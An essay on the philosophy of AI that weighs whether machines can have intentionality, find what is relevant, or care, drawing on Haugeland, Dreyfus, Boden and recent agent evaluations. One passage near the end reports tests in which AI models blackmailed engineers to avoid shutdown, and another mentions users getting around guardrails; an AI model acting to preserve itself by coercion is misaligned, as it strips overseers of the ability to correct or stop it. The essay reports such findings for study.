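*Authentic intentionality* opens with the claim that cognition presupposes intentionality, which means being about something. If thinking is a kind of computation, then that computation must also be about something. This raises the question of what makes it about something if it doesn't get its meaning from people, the way a shopping list does.

In 1985 Haugeland had proposed a simpler account, on which symbols have original intentionality when they change in ways that suit their meanings. Adams and Maher recount it in *Cognitive Spread*. If "All frogs eat insects" and "Fido is a frog" are written on a sheet of paper, not much happens to the words. If the words are written on the backs of busy ants, they move around a lot, but most likely in ways that have nothing to do with frogs. But if someone comes to believe both sentences, she will probably form a new belief,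 that Fido eats insects. Adams and Maher object that calculators also meet Haugeland's condition. When someone types in 7 × 8, the display changes to 56, which suits what the numerals mean, yet hardly anyone thinks that the calculator has thoughts about numbers.

They repair the proposal with Haugeland's later theory. On their account, the calculator doesn't care about getting things right, and they describe three levels of self-criticism that show such care. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps his memories in a notebook. The notebook lists the Museum of Modern Art at 11 East 53rd Street. He finds no museum there, telephones, and changes "East" to "West". After several misleading entries, he realises that what he writes when drunk is unreliable, and he changes his habits. Later his hands shake so badly that he cannot read his own writing, and he gives up being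 someone who records his memories in a notebook. The first two changes are examples of ordinary responsibility, while giving up the notebook is like a scientific crisis on a small, everyday scale.

A program could correct an address in a database or stop trusting a bad source, so this behaviour alone does not distinguish Otto from a machine. Adams and Maher stress that he *ought* to reject the false entry, whatever he does. But they explain this "ought" by saying that otherwise he would not be functioning properly, which comes close to the biological idea that Haugeland rejected in the case of the bird. The theory requires Otto to hold himself to the standard, and his corrections are only evidence that he does.

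### Why the commitment is not a final goal

A father playing chess with his small daughter may be trying to lose while she is trying to win, but both are committed to the standards of chess. If he secretly slips his queen into his pocket, he has stopped playing chess, so this isn't a way of losing. Nobody could win or lose without this commitment, so it can't be the same thing as wanting to win or lose.

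The expected-utility formula contains a similar difference. The utility function U ranks outcomes, but it does not determine whether the machine has identified an outcome correctly, such as whether the thing in the tray is a paperclip or a staple. Existential commitment concerns getting that identification right. A programmer could make accuracy the final goal by choosing a U that counts true beliefs, but something would still have to determine which beliefs were true. Existential commitment also includes a readiness to give up what one is committed to, which having a final goal does not require. Haugeland's argument therefore does not directly rule out any final goal. Whether someone with such a commitment could keep one goal fixed forever is a separate question.

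### Whether wanting accurate beliefs would be enough

Papineau (1999) argues that all the norms of judgement derive from moral or personal values, and that judgement has no special norms of its own. He gives the aim of truth a central role. If he is right, people may be answerable to the evidence without any special commitment. It might be enough to want something that true beliefs would help them get.

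An optimizer has an interest of this sort. In the workshop by the beach, running the wire press scored 840 expected paperclips and sending out the robot scored 440. If the wire is brittle, the press has only a 0.2 chance of yielding 1,000 paperclips rather than 200, so running it scores 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 200 = 360, and sending the robot is better. Suppose the machine gives brittle wire a one in four chance. Without a test, its best choice is the press, which scores 0.75 × 840 + 0.25 × 360 = 720. With a perfect test, it can run the press when the wire is good and send the robot when it is brittle, which scores 0.75 × 840 + 0.25 × 440 = 740. The test is therefore worth up to 20 expected paperclips, even though the utility function gives no value to truth.

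Haugeland could answer that this calculation already treats "the wire is brittle" as a hypothesis about the wire, which is what he was trying to explain. A wish for accuracy cannot make it one, since nobody can want her beliefs to be accurate unless they are already about something. Toribio borrows an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor that supports a similar conclusion. Saying "I'm sorry" can restore contact after a quarrel because of what the words mean. A loud explosion nearby might alarm the other person so much that she forgot the quarrel, but the explosion would mean nothing. An event's usefulness does not give it a meaning, and an optimizer is interested in its own beliefs only for their usefulness.

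This argument works against the view that an interest in accuracy could create intentionality out of nothing. It is weaker against the view that intentionality comes from elsewhere, such as a history of selection, as in Toribio's account of the bird. An optimizer whose states had intentionality from such a source could be mistaken about wire and would have a reason to find out whether it was. It would not be responsible for its errors as Joe is for his, but nothing so far shows that it would therefore fail at any task.

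Replacing theories that work for bad reasons may be such a task. Adams and Maher point out that Copernicus knew Ptolemy's astronomy could predict the planets' movements accurately, but abandoned it because he had come to think its success was accidental. An optimizer interested only in predictions would also have some reason to look for a better theory, because accidental success can end when conditions change. It could justify the search as long as this did not reduce its production of paperclips too much.

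A harder problem lies in the formula itself, which starts from a set of possible outcomes and uses evidence only to move probability among them. If the whole set describes the world in the wrong terms, shifting probabilities won't correct it, and the formula contains no instruction for replacing the set. This is the kind of situation that calls for authentic responsibility. A designer could add a procedure that builds new sets of outcomes and scores them by how well they predict, so the gap does not prove that optimizers can't change their theories this way, but the formula gives no reason to choose that procedure over another.

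### Cats that turn out to be robots

Jackman accepts that people cannot test their findings unless they hold firmly to some general beliefs, but he objects to the special status Haugeland gives those beliefs. On Haugeland's account, a standard can make findings conflict with each other but not with the standard itself, and to repair the constitutive skills "is to change the game". Standards can therefore prove unworkable but never false. Jackman compares this with the mathematician Henri Poincaré's view of geometry, on which the axioms define points and lines and so cannot be false of them. Haugeland's account is thus close to conventionalism, and it suits chess much better than zoology.

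Jackman takes an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which everything people have ever called a cat turns out to be a robot. We would naturally say that people were wrong about cats, but if being an animal was one of the standards for being a cat, Haugeland seems forced to say that there were no cats. He even wrote that objects that bring down their standards "annihilate themselves". The consequences for the history of science are odder still. Aristotle's followers had standards for moving bodies that proved unworkable, and Jackman argues that on this view their terms were about constructs in an elaborate fantasy, though it seems obvious that they were wrong about real falling stones.

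Haugeland had already given a partial answer. He wrote that constitution "is not free". Standards last only as long as the combinations they exclude don't turn up, and people find out by observation whether they do. Conventions don't face this risk. A country can change which side of the road it drives on, but no experiment could show that the left was the wrong side. He also allowed that in empirical inquiry, unlike in games, people repair both kinds of skill. This shows that his standards aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't make them capable of being false, and Jackman seems to be right about cats.

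But the argument for commitment doesn't need the disputed part. The walker has to keep her understanding of deer and cows fixed while she works out what she saw, but she can still accept that zoologists might one day prove her wrong about deer. Jackman's amendment even makes authentic responsibility easier to understand. A physicist who gives up Newton's theory admits that she was wrong about gravity, rather than claiming to have taken up a different subject.

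### Brains and proofs

A neuroscientist may wonder whether detecting errors requires any commitment from the person. Sensory systems evolved and develop in surroundings with stable statistics, where solid things persist and a shape half hidden by a tree usually continues behind it. The brain comes to reflect these regularities, and it could then treat some combinations of signals as errors. Haugeland could reply that an expectation is not yet a standard, because the brain may simply adjust its expectations when the regularities change. Revising so casually would make testing pointless. His account needs someone who thinks the findings ought to fit together and looks for the fault when they don't.

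But people's ability to examine their own standards presumably depends on mechanisms too. Haugeland can accept that brains make commitment possible and still deny that describing the brain explains what commitment is, much as describing the vocal cords does not explain what a promise is. If he accepts that brains make commitment possible, though, nothing in the argument rules out other machinery doing the same.

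Haugeland's examples come from games and science, but an idea can also be about the number 7, as he and Dennett note in *Intentionality* (1987). No laboratory tests ideas about 7. Mathematics still fits his account quite well. A contradiction is like an illegal move in a game, and a single one can bring down a whole theory. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege that a contradiction followed from the axioms on which Frege had hoped to found arithmetic, and Frege admitted in print that this had shaken the foundations of his work.

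Philosophy is harder to fit into Haugeland's theory. The claim that thought requires commitment is itself a thought, and it isn't clear what findings could count against it. A clear case of someone thinking about objects with no concern for error would count against it, but anyone who already held the theory could deny that this was thinking, as Lemelin denies that language models understand. Perhaps someone reflecting on what thought is has stepped back from all her particular commitments, and her reflection isn't answerable to anything in the way that astronomy is answerable to the planets. If so, Haugeland's theory holds at most for thought about things in the world. Restricting the theory in this way would not exempt the optimizer, because paperclips are things in the world.

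### Carpenters and scientists

Haugeland tied both reading and taking responsibility to the question of who one is. In *Objectivity and Reflection in Heidegger’s Theory of Intentionality*, McKinney argues that identity cannot explain this much. McKinney criticizes a common interpretation of Heidegger, which the paper calls the Primacy of Care thesis. On this interpretation, people can respond intelligently to objects because of the identities they happen to have taken on. For example, a carpenter is answerable to the proper use of hammers because she is trying to be a carpenter.

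But nobody has to be a carpenter. If standards get their authority from an optional identity, a person may respond to things only as that identity requires, whatever those things are really like. McKinney adds that the explanation is circular. To think of herself as a carpenter, a person must already be able to think, so the law of non-contradiction must already apply to her. Her identity as a carpenter is itself something she has in mind, so it cannot explain how she has anything in mind.

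McKinney credits Haugeland's 2000 essay with pioneering a reply to the worry about objectivity. On this reply, authentic commitment to an identity can give a person access to things as they are. An astronomer who is prepared to lose her theory, and with it her standing as the kind of astronomer she has been, cares more about getting the planets right than about keeping her identity. That seems a good answer to the charge that she sees only what suits her. To escape the circle as well, Haugeland would have to say that holding herself to the standards of astronomy is what makes her an astronomer, so she does not first choose the identity and then accept its standards. This may be true of astronomy, but she had to be able to think before she took it up.

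McKinney's own solution is to stop treating identity as basic. Heidegger traces the purpose of hammering back to shelter from bad weather and mentions no occupation. McKinney proposes that everything people do serves to sustain their openness to the world, meaning their ability to make sense of the things and people around them, and that they understand who they are by sustaining it. This seems to improve Haugeland's argument, because a person can lose that ability whatever her job is, so she always has a stake in keeping it. It may also make the requirement easier for a machine to meet, since a being without the personality that Haugeland thought computers lacked might still have something to lose.

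## Dreyfus: concern as what makes things relevant

A chess player can investigate a bishop on a square of the wrong colour only if she notices it. She picks it out from the other pieces, the clock, the spectators and everything she remembers about her opponent, without going through them one by one. Hubert Dreyfus thought that people can do this because they are involved in what they are doing, and that computers, lacking this involvement, could not. Haugeland's theory of commitment was about what makes a thinker answerable for mistakes, whereas Dreyfus asked how a thinker finds what matters. His answer implied limits on what machines could do, so their performance can count against it.

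### The box in the pen

In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that computers would never translate well without human help. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a short passage about a boy who finds his toy box. A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for a small child, and a translator into most languages has to choose. Readers choose the playpen because they know that a toy box is too big for a writing pen. Bar-Hillel concluded that a program would need a universal encyclopaedia to do the same, an idea he called "utterly chimerical".

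As with Haugeland's sentence about the raincoat, even with an encyclopaedia the program would still have to pick out what mattered, here size, from everything it knew about boxes and pens. A programmer could add a rule to compare sizes whenever one thing is in another. But in a spy story the box might be a tiny case of film hidden in a fountain pen, so the program would first have to work out what kind of story it was reading, and which words showed that.

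Any fact a system knows might bear on a situation, and the relevance problem is how the system can find the ones that do without checking them all. That soon becomes impossible because facts can matter in combination, and thirty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a billion ways. *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007) describes one version, the frame problem, in which something in the world changes and a program must determine which facts in its description of the world still hold. If John carries a box of toys to the kitchen, the toys move too, but the colour of the box and the date of his birthday don't change.

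Marvin Minsky, head of MIT's AI laboratory, thought that a few million facts about objects and their functions would give a computer common sense. To organise them he proposed frames, which are descriptions of typical situations. A frame for a birthday party would list what is normally relevant there, with default assumptions for anything nobody mentions. Dreyfus objected that a program has to recognise a birthday party before it can use the birthday frame. It would need another frame to do that, then another to select that one, and so on. He saw this regress as a sign that the whole approach was wrong. Researchers of the 1960s and early 1970s avoided the problem by using "micro-worlds", artificial settings in which they had fixed the few possibly relevant features beforehand. According to Dreyfus, nobody managed to extend the results to everyday life.

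Having a goal does not solve the problem either. A fact, such as the wire being brittle, is relevant to the workshop machine if learning it could change which action scores highest. This definition works for any goal, but to find the relevant facts this way, the machine would have to rescore its actions for every fact and every combination of facts, which again means checking everything.

### How things stand out

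Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, contrasted this predicament with the human ability to "zero in" on what matters. He argued that people can do this because they meet things as "already interrelated and full of meaning". Their bodies, needs and projects have organised the situation before they start to think about it, so they do not begin with neutral facts and then look for the important ones. Involved concern is this engaged stance, from which some things appear relevant and others do not.

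Following Heidegger, Dreyfus warned against treating significance as a value attached to a fact. He argued that describing a hammer as wood and steel with the added property of being for hammering leaves out how hammers relate to nails and other tools, the point of building things, and the skill of using a hammer. The added property is one more fact, and a system given that fact still has to find out when it matters. The expected-utility maximizer fits the picture Heidegger rejected, because it attaches numbers to outcomes after something else has settled which differences between them are worth representing.

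Dreyfus illustrated his alternative with a classroom. A teacher ignores the chalk dust in the corners and the marks on the desks but attends to the marks on the blackboard. If the room gets too warm, she feels drawn to open the windows. She takes for granted that writing on the board will not affect the windows, even if she writes "open windows". She never works this out, because years in classrooms have changed how a classroom looks to her. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty called this feedback between experience and perception the intentional arc. Similarly, learning her way around a city changes how the streets look to someone, so she does not have to consult a mental map.

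This explains familiar relevance better than new relevance. Dreyfus's hard case was a bet on a horse race. Usually only the horse's age, its past performance, the jockey and the competition matter. But the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's recent fight with the owner may be decisive, and an experienced bettor can recognise such a fact when she comes across it. In 2007 Dreyfus admitted that this ability "seems magical". He then proposed that situations that were relevant in the past stay at the edge of a person's awareness and draw her attention when they might matter again. That would work for a bettor who had once lost money on a horse with an allergy. But a bettor who had never heard of an allergic horse would have to connect what she knows about hay fever with what she knows about racing, and the proposal doesn't explain how she does it.

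### Ants, penguins and a rabbit

By 2007 several researchers had tried to build machines without Minsky's stored descriptions. Rodney Brooks at MIT made mobile robots that continually read their sensors and had no internal model of the world to go out of date. Brooks thought this dealt with the frame problem. Dreyfus called the work an important advance, but said the robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings, much as ants do. They could not learn that something new had become significant, so Dreyfus concluded that Brooks had avoided the problem.

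Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett later planned a humanoid robot, Cog, which was meant to have speech and hand-eye coordination. Dreyfus wrote that it achieved none of its goals and was already in a museum. He accused Dennett of the first-step fallacy, Bar-Hillel's term for assuming that early success in a simple case is progress towards the hard one. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this assumption to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards flight to the moon.

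Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game in which penguins and the player kick blocks of ice at each other. Pengi represented a block by its role in the action, for example as something to kick now, regardless of which block it was. Dreyfus conceded that Agre had understood Heidegger's account of tools better than he himself had at the time. On that account, people experience a tool in use as a call to act and hardly as an object at all. But Dreyfus judged Pengi a dead end for the same reason as Brooks's robots, because fixed rules connected each role with a response and the program learned nothing.

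He had more hope for the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who studied how rabbits smell. In Freeman's model, a hungry rabbit sniffs around until it finds food. Connections then strengthen between neurons in its olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first receives smells. The better the food satisfied the rabbit's need, the more they strengthen. When the rabbit is next hungry and smells something similar, activity across the whole bulb settles into a particular pattern, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Freeman found that the pattern depended more on what the smell meant to the rabbit, such as something to eat, than on the chemical stimulus. When the rabbit learned a new smell, all the other patterns shifted slightly. In the model, if an action is going badly, the brain moves into another pattern and the rabbit tries something else.

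Dreyfus valued this model because the rabbit's needs have already shaped what it perceives, so it never has to search a store of facts for the relevant ones. Freeman had also programmed the model on a digital computer, so computation was not the obstacle. As early as 1972, Dreyfus had allowed that one could in principle build an artificial agent from components sufficiently like a human being's. In 2007 he concluded that a machine acting intelligently in the human world would need "a model of a body very much like ours", along with needs, desires, pleasures, pains and a cultural background. He thought there was no chance of building such a model.

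The rabbit example also shows how far Dreyfus was from Haugeland, for whom giving a damn includes caring about who one is, which a rabbit presumably does not do. Dreyfus said that in this essay he was setting aside the meaning found only in human lives to concentrate on the significance that people share with animals. If he is right, relevance requires concern, but the concern may be much simpler than Heidegger's care. He insisted on a human body because he also required the machine to find the same things relevant as people do.

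In a footnote, Dreyfus added that Freeman's model needs help from reinforcement learning, a method in which a system adjusts its behaviour according to the reward it gets. As the rabbit approaches the carrot, its brain has to monitor the expected reward and switch to another action if it drops. Dreyfus's explanation of how the carrot comes to stand out requires only that success and failure change what the animal responds to. In a computer, the reward is a number, and a number can bring about that change. Someone who grounds concern in metabolism would say that hunger is different, because the rabbit will die if it doesn't eat, but Dreyfus's explanation doesn't depend on that difference.

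### Nurses who stayed detached

Dreyfus and his brother made a related claim about skill. In *Mind over Machine* (1986) they described five stages on the way from novice to expert. A novice nurse follows rules that apply regardless of the situation, such as reporting a blood pressure below a certain figure. An advanced beginner also recognises things she has learned from examples, such as how a patient looks when struggling to breathe. Soon she notices far more than she can act on. To become competent she has to decide what to attend to, and she has no rule for doing this, so she feels responsible for the result. At the proficient stage she sees at once what matters but still has to think about what to do. An expert usually sees what to do as well.

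On this account, emotional involvement carries the learner past competence. She is elated when her plan works and upset when it fails, and this gradually changes what stands out to her on the ward. If she protects herself by going back to the rules, she stops improving.

The evidence came largely from Patricia Benner, a nursing researcher who applied the model in *From Novice to Expert* (1984) and later led a study of about 130 hospital nurses, most of them in intensive care. Dreyfus cited her finding that trainees who did not stay emotionally involved failed to develop further and eventually burned out. That fits the theory, but the research relied on interviews and observation, so it cannot easily establish whether involvement improves skill. A nurse might get involved because her work is going well, or exhaustion might make her both detached and careless. The researchers also used the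 five stages to interpret what the nurses told them, so the study is a weak test of the stages.

If involvement does cause expertise in nurses, a likely reason is that it makes them practise. A nurse who is upset by a mistake goes over it on the way home and looks out for the same signs the next day. A machine can train on a failure thousands of times because an engineer has set it to do so, and it may get the benefit without being upset.

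### The only way, or one of several

The examples of the rabbit and the nurses support the claim that concern is one way to solve the relevance problem. Dreyfus needed the stronger claim that it is the only way, and he argued for it by ruling out two alternatives. He held that stored facts lead to a regress of frames and that fixed responses leave out learning. That left only a being whose needs and experience make things stand out. This argument fails if he overlooked another option.

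The Dreyfus brothers considered neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of many connections, in a 1988 essay. They expected a network to run into the relevance problem when it had to generalise, because any set of examples is similar in countless ways. They argued that it would have to share human needs, desires and emotions, and have a body like ours, to pick out the similarities that matter to people.

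Today's language models are neural networks, and they fit neither of the approaches Dreyfus rejected. Freeman had contrasted brains with computer memories, in which each item has its own compartment and adding a new one leaves the others unchanged. Training a language model on one text alters connections it uses for many others, so it has no such compartments. When it processes the passage about Little John, it compares "pen" with each earlier word and uses weights learned in training to determine how much each should affect the result. Comparing every word of a thousand-word passage with the words before it takes about half a million comparisons in one round. The model checks the whole passage, which takes a computer little work, but it does not search through everything it has learned.

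Such a mechanism could still fail in practice. Dreyfus always accepted that formal domains such as chess and logic suit machines, because their rules determine what can be relevant. The theorems that AI systems have proved therefore provide little evidence about his claim, and long tasks in software and office work are a better test of it.

### A week of work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task an AI agent can handle. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of work for a human expert. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing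 the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The exact lengths are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. With an error that large, a horizon of one 40-hour week could be anywhere from about 17 hours, which is still two days of work, to 92 hours.

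For METR, a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. An agent has to find the few lines of code and earlier results that bear on the latest failure, without being given a list of them. This task is much harder to dismiss as a micro-world than Pengi's game was.

Still, METR designs most of these tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with results a computer can check. A follower of Dreyfus could say that whoever wrote each task had already decided much of what was relevant. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole.

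Results from office work are similarly mixed. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes training the model to "pull only the context that matters" into documents, and to ask a question when the answer could change the outcome. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work on which its predecessor scored 18.1%. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

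AI models have the most trouble with tasks that include deciding what is worth doing. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that people still judged which ideas to pursue.

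Dreyfus might have predicted this pattern, since someone with no stake in a field may well struggle to see which of its questions matter. But there are at least two other explanations. Reinforcement learning is easier to apply where a computer can check the answer, as Newsroom America points out, so developers have been able to train these models harder on code than on choosing a research direction. Agents may also lack context. METR compares its agents with people who are new to a project, and notes that an experienced employee can draw on past conversations and unwritten knowledge. A new employee lacks that context however much she cares about the job.

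The trend also favours these explanations. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. As far as anyone knows, developers did not give the models needs or a body during that year. AI agents also don't always fail where Dreyfus would have expected. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own research. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, which presumably involve noticing that something is going wrong, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving running trained models. If lack of concern were the main obstacle, we would expect agents to find the coding easier than the checks.

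The claim that only an involved being can find what is relevant therefore looks false for a wide range of open-ended work. It may still be true that a machine without concern will always fall short of the best human judgment about what is worth doing. Machines fall short now, which is consistent with this weaker claim, but the gap is closing, so it is poor evidence that they always will.

### Relevance learned from people who cared

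A defender of Dreyfus could point to the remaining failures, but a better reply is that language models learn from text written by people with bodies, needs and projects. Parents wrote about playpens because they had children to keep safe. Programmers wrote about the bug that took them a weekend to fix and left out the colour of the desk. What people mentioned and what they left out reflect what mattered to them. A model trained on billions of such choices can reproduce them, so its sense of relevance comes from human concern. On this view, the models have copied the results of the human solution to the relevance problem rather than found a second one.

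This is a plausible account of where much of the ability comes from, and it explains why a machine without a human body can find the same things relevant as people do, which Dreyfus thought impossible. It suggests that models should do worst in situations unlike anything people have written about. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, comes fairly close to testing that. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it, and on 96% of the levels it needed no more actions than the human baseline. The result does not refute the reply, because people designed those environments and the model could use everything it had learned from text. It does show that a sense of relevance learned from people can carry over to new problems. Training by reward complicates the account, because a model that tries things and keeps what works can pick up on something no writer mentioned, though the defender can answer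 that people chose the rewards.

But the reply gives up Dreyfus's claim that a being that finds its way around must itself be involved, and that a machine without needs like ours could not learn to act intelligently in our world. If a model can take over the results of other people's concern, it does not need any of its own. The borrowing also doesn't show that the ability isn't real, since people borrow much of their own sense of what is relevant and can use it well. Children learn from adults which plants to avoid and which noises from a car mean trouble, and a nurse who has read about a rare complication may recognise it the first time she sees it. A defender of Dreyfus can say that the child, unlike the machine, also cares about being poisoned, but solving the relevance problem no longer requires such caring.

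The remaining claim is historical, that nothing could be relevant now unless there had been concern somewhere. Nobody has tested this properly. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, but Go is a formal domain, and every general-purpose system has learned from human writing. Even if the historical claim is true, it does not count against the paperclip maximizer. A machine could learn from human text that brittle wire snaps and that guards get careless towards the end of a shift, and use both facts to make paperclips.

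## Whether caring needs a living body, and whether a machine could care

A machine that has learned from people what is relevant may still have nothing at stake in what it does. Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, thought this was true of every computer. *Robot says* (Boden, 2018) starts with a Henry James story about John Marcher, who is convinced that something sets him apart from everyone else. Nobody has ever really mattered to him, not even the woman he has treated considerately for years. Boden wrote that this makes Marcher different from other people but not from AI systems, "for which nothing matters". Her New York Times obituary, *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025), quotes the essay's claim that a computer's "goals" are "empty of feeling".

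If Boden was right, the optimizer does not care about anything, as the third premise of the argument against it requires. According to the Dukakis Institute's *Robots wont take over the world because of their lack of emotions*, her reason was that living creatures need food, warmth and sleep, and their hormones and nervous systems drive them to find these, while a machine's goals come from people.

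### The argument from life

Hans Jonas, a former student of Heidegger's, had made an argument of this kind in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He compared animals with machines that correct themselves by feedback, such as thermostats. Such a machine still exists when it is switched off, but an animal's cells constantly break down, and it exists only as long as it keeps rebuilding them from what it eats and breathes.

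Biologists call this self-production autopoiesis. The reactions in a cell make the membrane that holds them together, whereas a factory makes something other than itself. Thompson (2011) defines living as "sense-making in precarious conditions". Sugar, for example, is food only when there is a bacterium that needs it. On this view, things can go well or badly for the bacterium itself, and it acts on the difference by swimming toward the sugar. Nothing can go well or badly for a program in this way, because it does not have to do anything to keep existing.

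Self-production alone is not enough to support the argument. Barrett points out that if the only standard is staying alive, all the states in which an organism survives are equally good for it. A cell with an hour's supply of sugar would be doing as well as one with a month's. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, added a further requirement, adaptivity. An adaptive organism registers that it is approaching the limit of what it can survive and turns back before reaching it, so its situation can be better or worse for it while it is still alive.

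But machines can regulate themselves too. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its battery runs low, and one reader of Conscious Entities' *meh bots* (2018), a blog post about Boden's lecture, called this exactly analogous to hunger. Another reader replied that the robot is only a clever arrangement of switches, and "wants" to recharge at best metaphorically. Jonas would have answered more precisely that a vacuum cleaner with a flat battery still exists and can be charged next month, whereas a mouse that goes without food for that long dies.

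This difference is real, but it may not be what makes things matter. Tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, can dry out until their metabolism practically stops, and start again when they get wet. A dried tardigrade exists without running, much as a switched-off machine does. If food matters to a mouse, it presumably also matters to an active tardigrade, so caring does not seem to require a body that dies when it stops.

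Defenders of the argument can still say that caring requires metabolism. Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, distinguished three senses of the word. In the weakest sense, creatures that exist only in software could be alive. In the second, some robots might be alive although their bodies have no biochemistry. The strictest sense requires a body that budgets and exchanges energy in a fairly complex way, which excludes software but does not obviously exclude a machine built to do this. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks that the physical stuff of the brain matters for consciousness, says that living systems have "skin in the game". According to Ball, in *Sorry Geoffrey Hinton, but AI isn't conscious*, another neuroscientist, Kevin Mitchell, accepted that the differences between neurons and silicon might matter but asked whether all of them do. Nobody has yet said which differences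 matter for caring.

### Values that evolved

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, adds natural selection to the argument. An animal that eats poisonous berries dies, but one whose ancestors evolved a dislike of bitter tastes spits them out and survives. Heylighen calls such mechanisms vicarious selectors because they act in place of natural selection. Learned associations, beliefs and social norms came later and help an animal or a person anticipate dangers that it cannot yet perceive. Since perception and learning evolved together with these selectors and for the same purpose, he concludes that evolved "intelligence is inherently value-laden".

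Heylighen argues that language models have "acquired preferences" but no inherent values. If a data centre lost power, the AI would stop without trying to restore the supply. He does not think a robot body would change this, because apart from its sensors, such a body is hard, inert material that needs only electricity. Dreyfus had asked for a body much like ours, but Heylighen requires one that constantly has to maintain itself.

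The claim that evolved intelligence is value-laden seems right for animals. This does not show that intelligence with a different history must have values of its own, and Heylighen himself describes language models as remarkably intelligent without values of their own. He still rejects the orthogonality thesis for these models because, he argues, they learn facts and values together from the same texts. For example, a model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly write something like "wrong".

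But people also write novels about murderers, and a model that can continue such a novel can predict what the murderer would say next. Heylighen concedes that users can sometimes get around a model's ethical guardrails. When they do, the model can still answer chemistry questions, so its knowledge evidently works without the values that came with it. Besides, Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, so a fact about how one kind of system usually turns out cannot refute it.

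There is also evidence against the claim that an AI would do nothing to keep itself running. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from several companies faced fictional ethical dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The tests show that a system that isn't alive, and has no metabolism to maintain, can act to preserve itself, but they don't show that survival mattered to the models. The models may have been imitating threatened characters in fiction, or reasoning that they could not finish their task once someone turned them off.

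### Whether Haugeland needs a living body

Haugeland did not base his argument on metabolism. The woman with the rat up her jeans was in no danger, and her embarrassment came from her sense of who she was. Similarly, an astronomer's survival doesn't depend on whether her theory holds up.

Epoché Magazine's *Heidegger's Bots* (2023) combines the two arguments by tying Haugeland's idea of responsibility to mortality. On this reading, people try to get things right because they eventually die if they don't, while a computer does not care where its next hour of electricity comes from. But most mistakes don't kill anyone. Haugeland also connected what Heidegger calls death with the possibility that a whole way of understanding things, and with it a person's way of life, might become unworkable, rather than taking it to be simply the end of an organism.

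The essay quotes Haugeland, who defines self-understanding as "my ability-to-be who I am" and gives being a teacher as his example. He says this ability includes understanding other things. A teacher has to be able to tell whether a pupil has grasped long division or only memorised the answers. If she can't, she is failing as a teacher, and that failure has nothing to do with her body's needs.

People can even let those needs go unmet for the sake of something that matters more. A hunger striker refuses to eat even as her weight falls. If things mattered to her only because they helped keep her body within its limits, the strike would have to be a malfunction. Jonas could rightly say that only a living being has a life to risk, but people also risk friendships, reputations and decades of work. Conscious Entities makes a related objection to Boden, that something about human motives is detached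 from the struggle to live.

Haugeland does not need the argument from life, and it would not be enough for him anyway, since rabbits are alive and presumably have no view of who they are. If a self-understanding is what is at stake, he still has to explain why a machine could not have one.

### A network that eats digits

Some researchers have tried to give machines needs. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) objected that designers had simply programmed earlier "homeostatic" systems to keep an arbitrary number within a range. They wanted a network whose own functioning depended on the things it had to recognise.

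Their network was small, with two hidden layers of 80 and 60 units, and learned to read handwritten digits. Its learning rate, which determines how much it changes after each example, started at 0.005. At regular intervals, say every hundred images, the network could "ingest" the current digit or leave it alone. Ingesting a digit from 5 to 9 could raise the rate, and ingesting one from 0 to 4 could lower it. A 7, for example, would raise the rate to 0.0055. To decide whether to ingest it, the program trained one simulated copy of the network at 0.0055 and another at 0.005 on the last hundred images, then compared how accurately they read those images. It accepted the 7 only if the copy trained at 0.0055 did better.

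The researchers also swapped the labels of two randomly chosen digits during training, so that every 0 might now count as a 9. Without any swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate than the homeostatic one. At 500 swaps per pass through the data, or one every hundred images, the fixed-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the homeostatic network kept improving. The pattern was the same with pictures of clothing.

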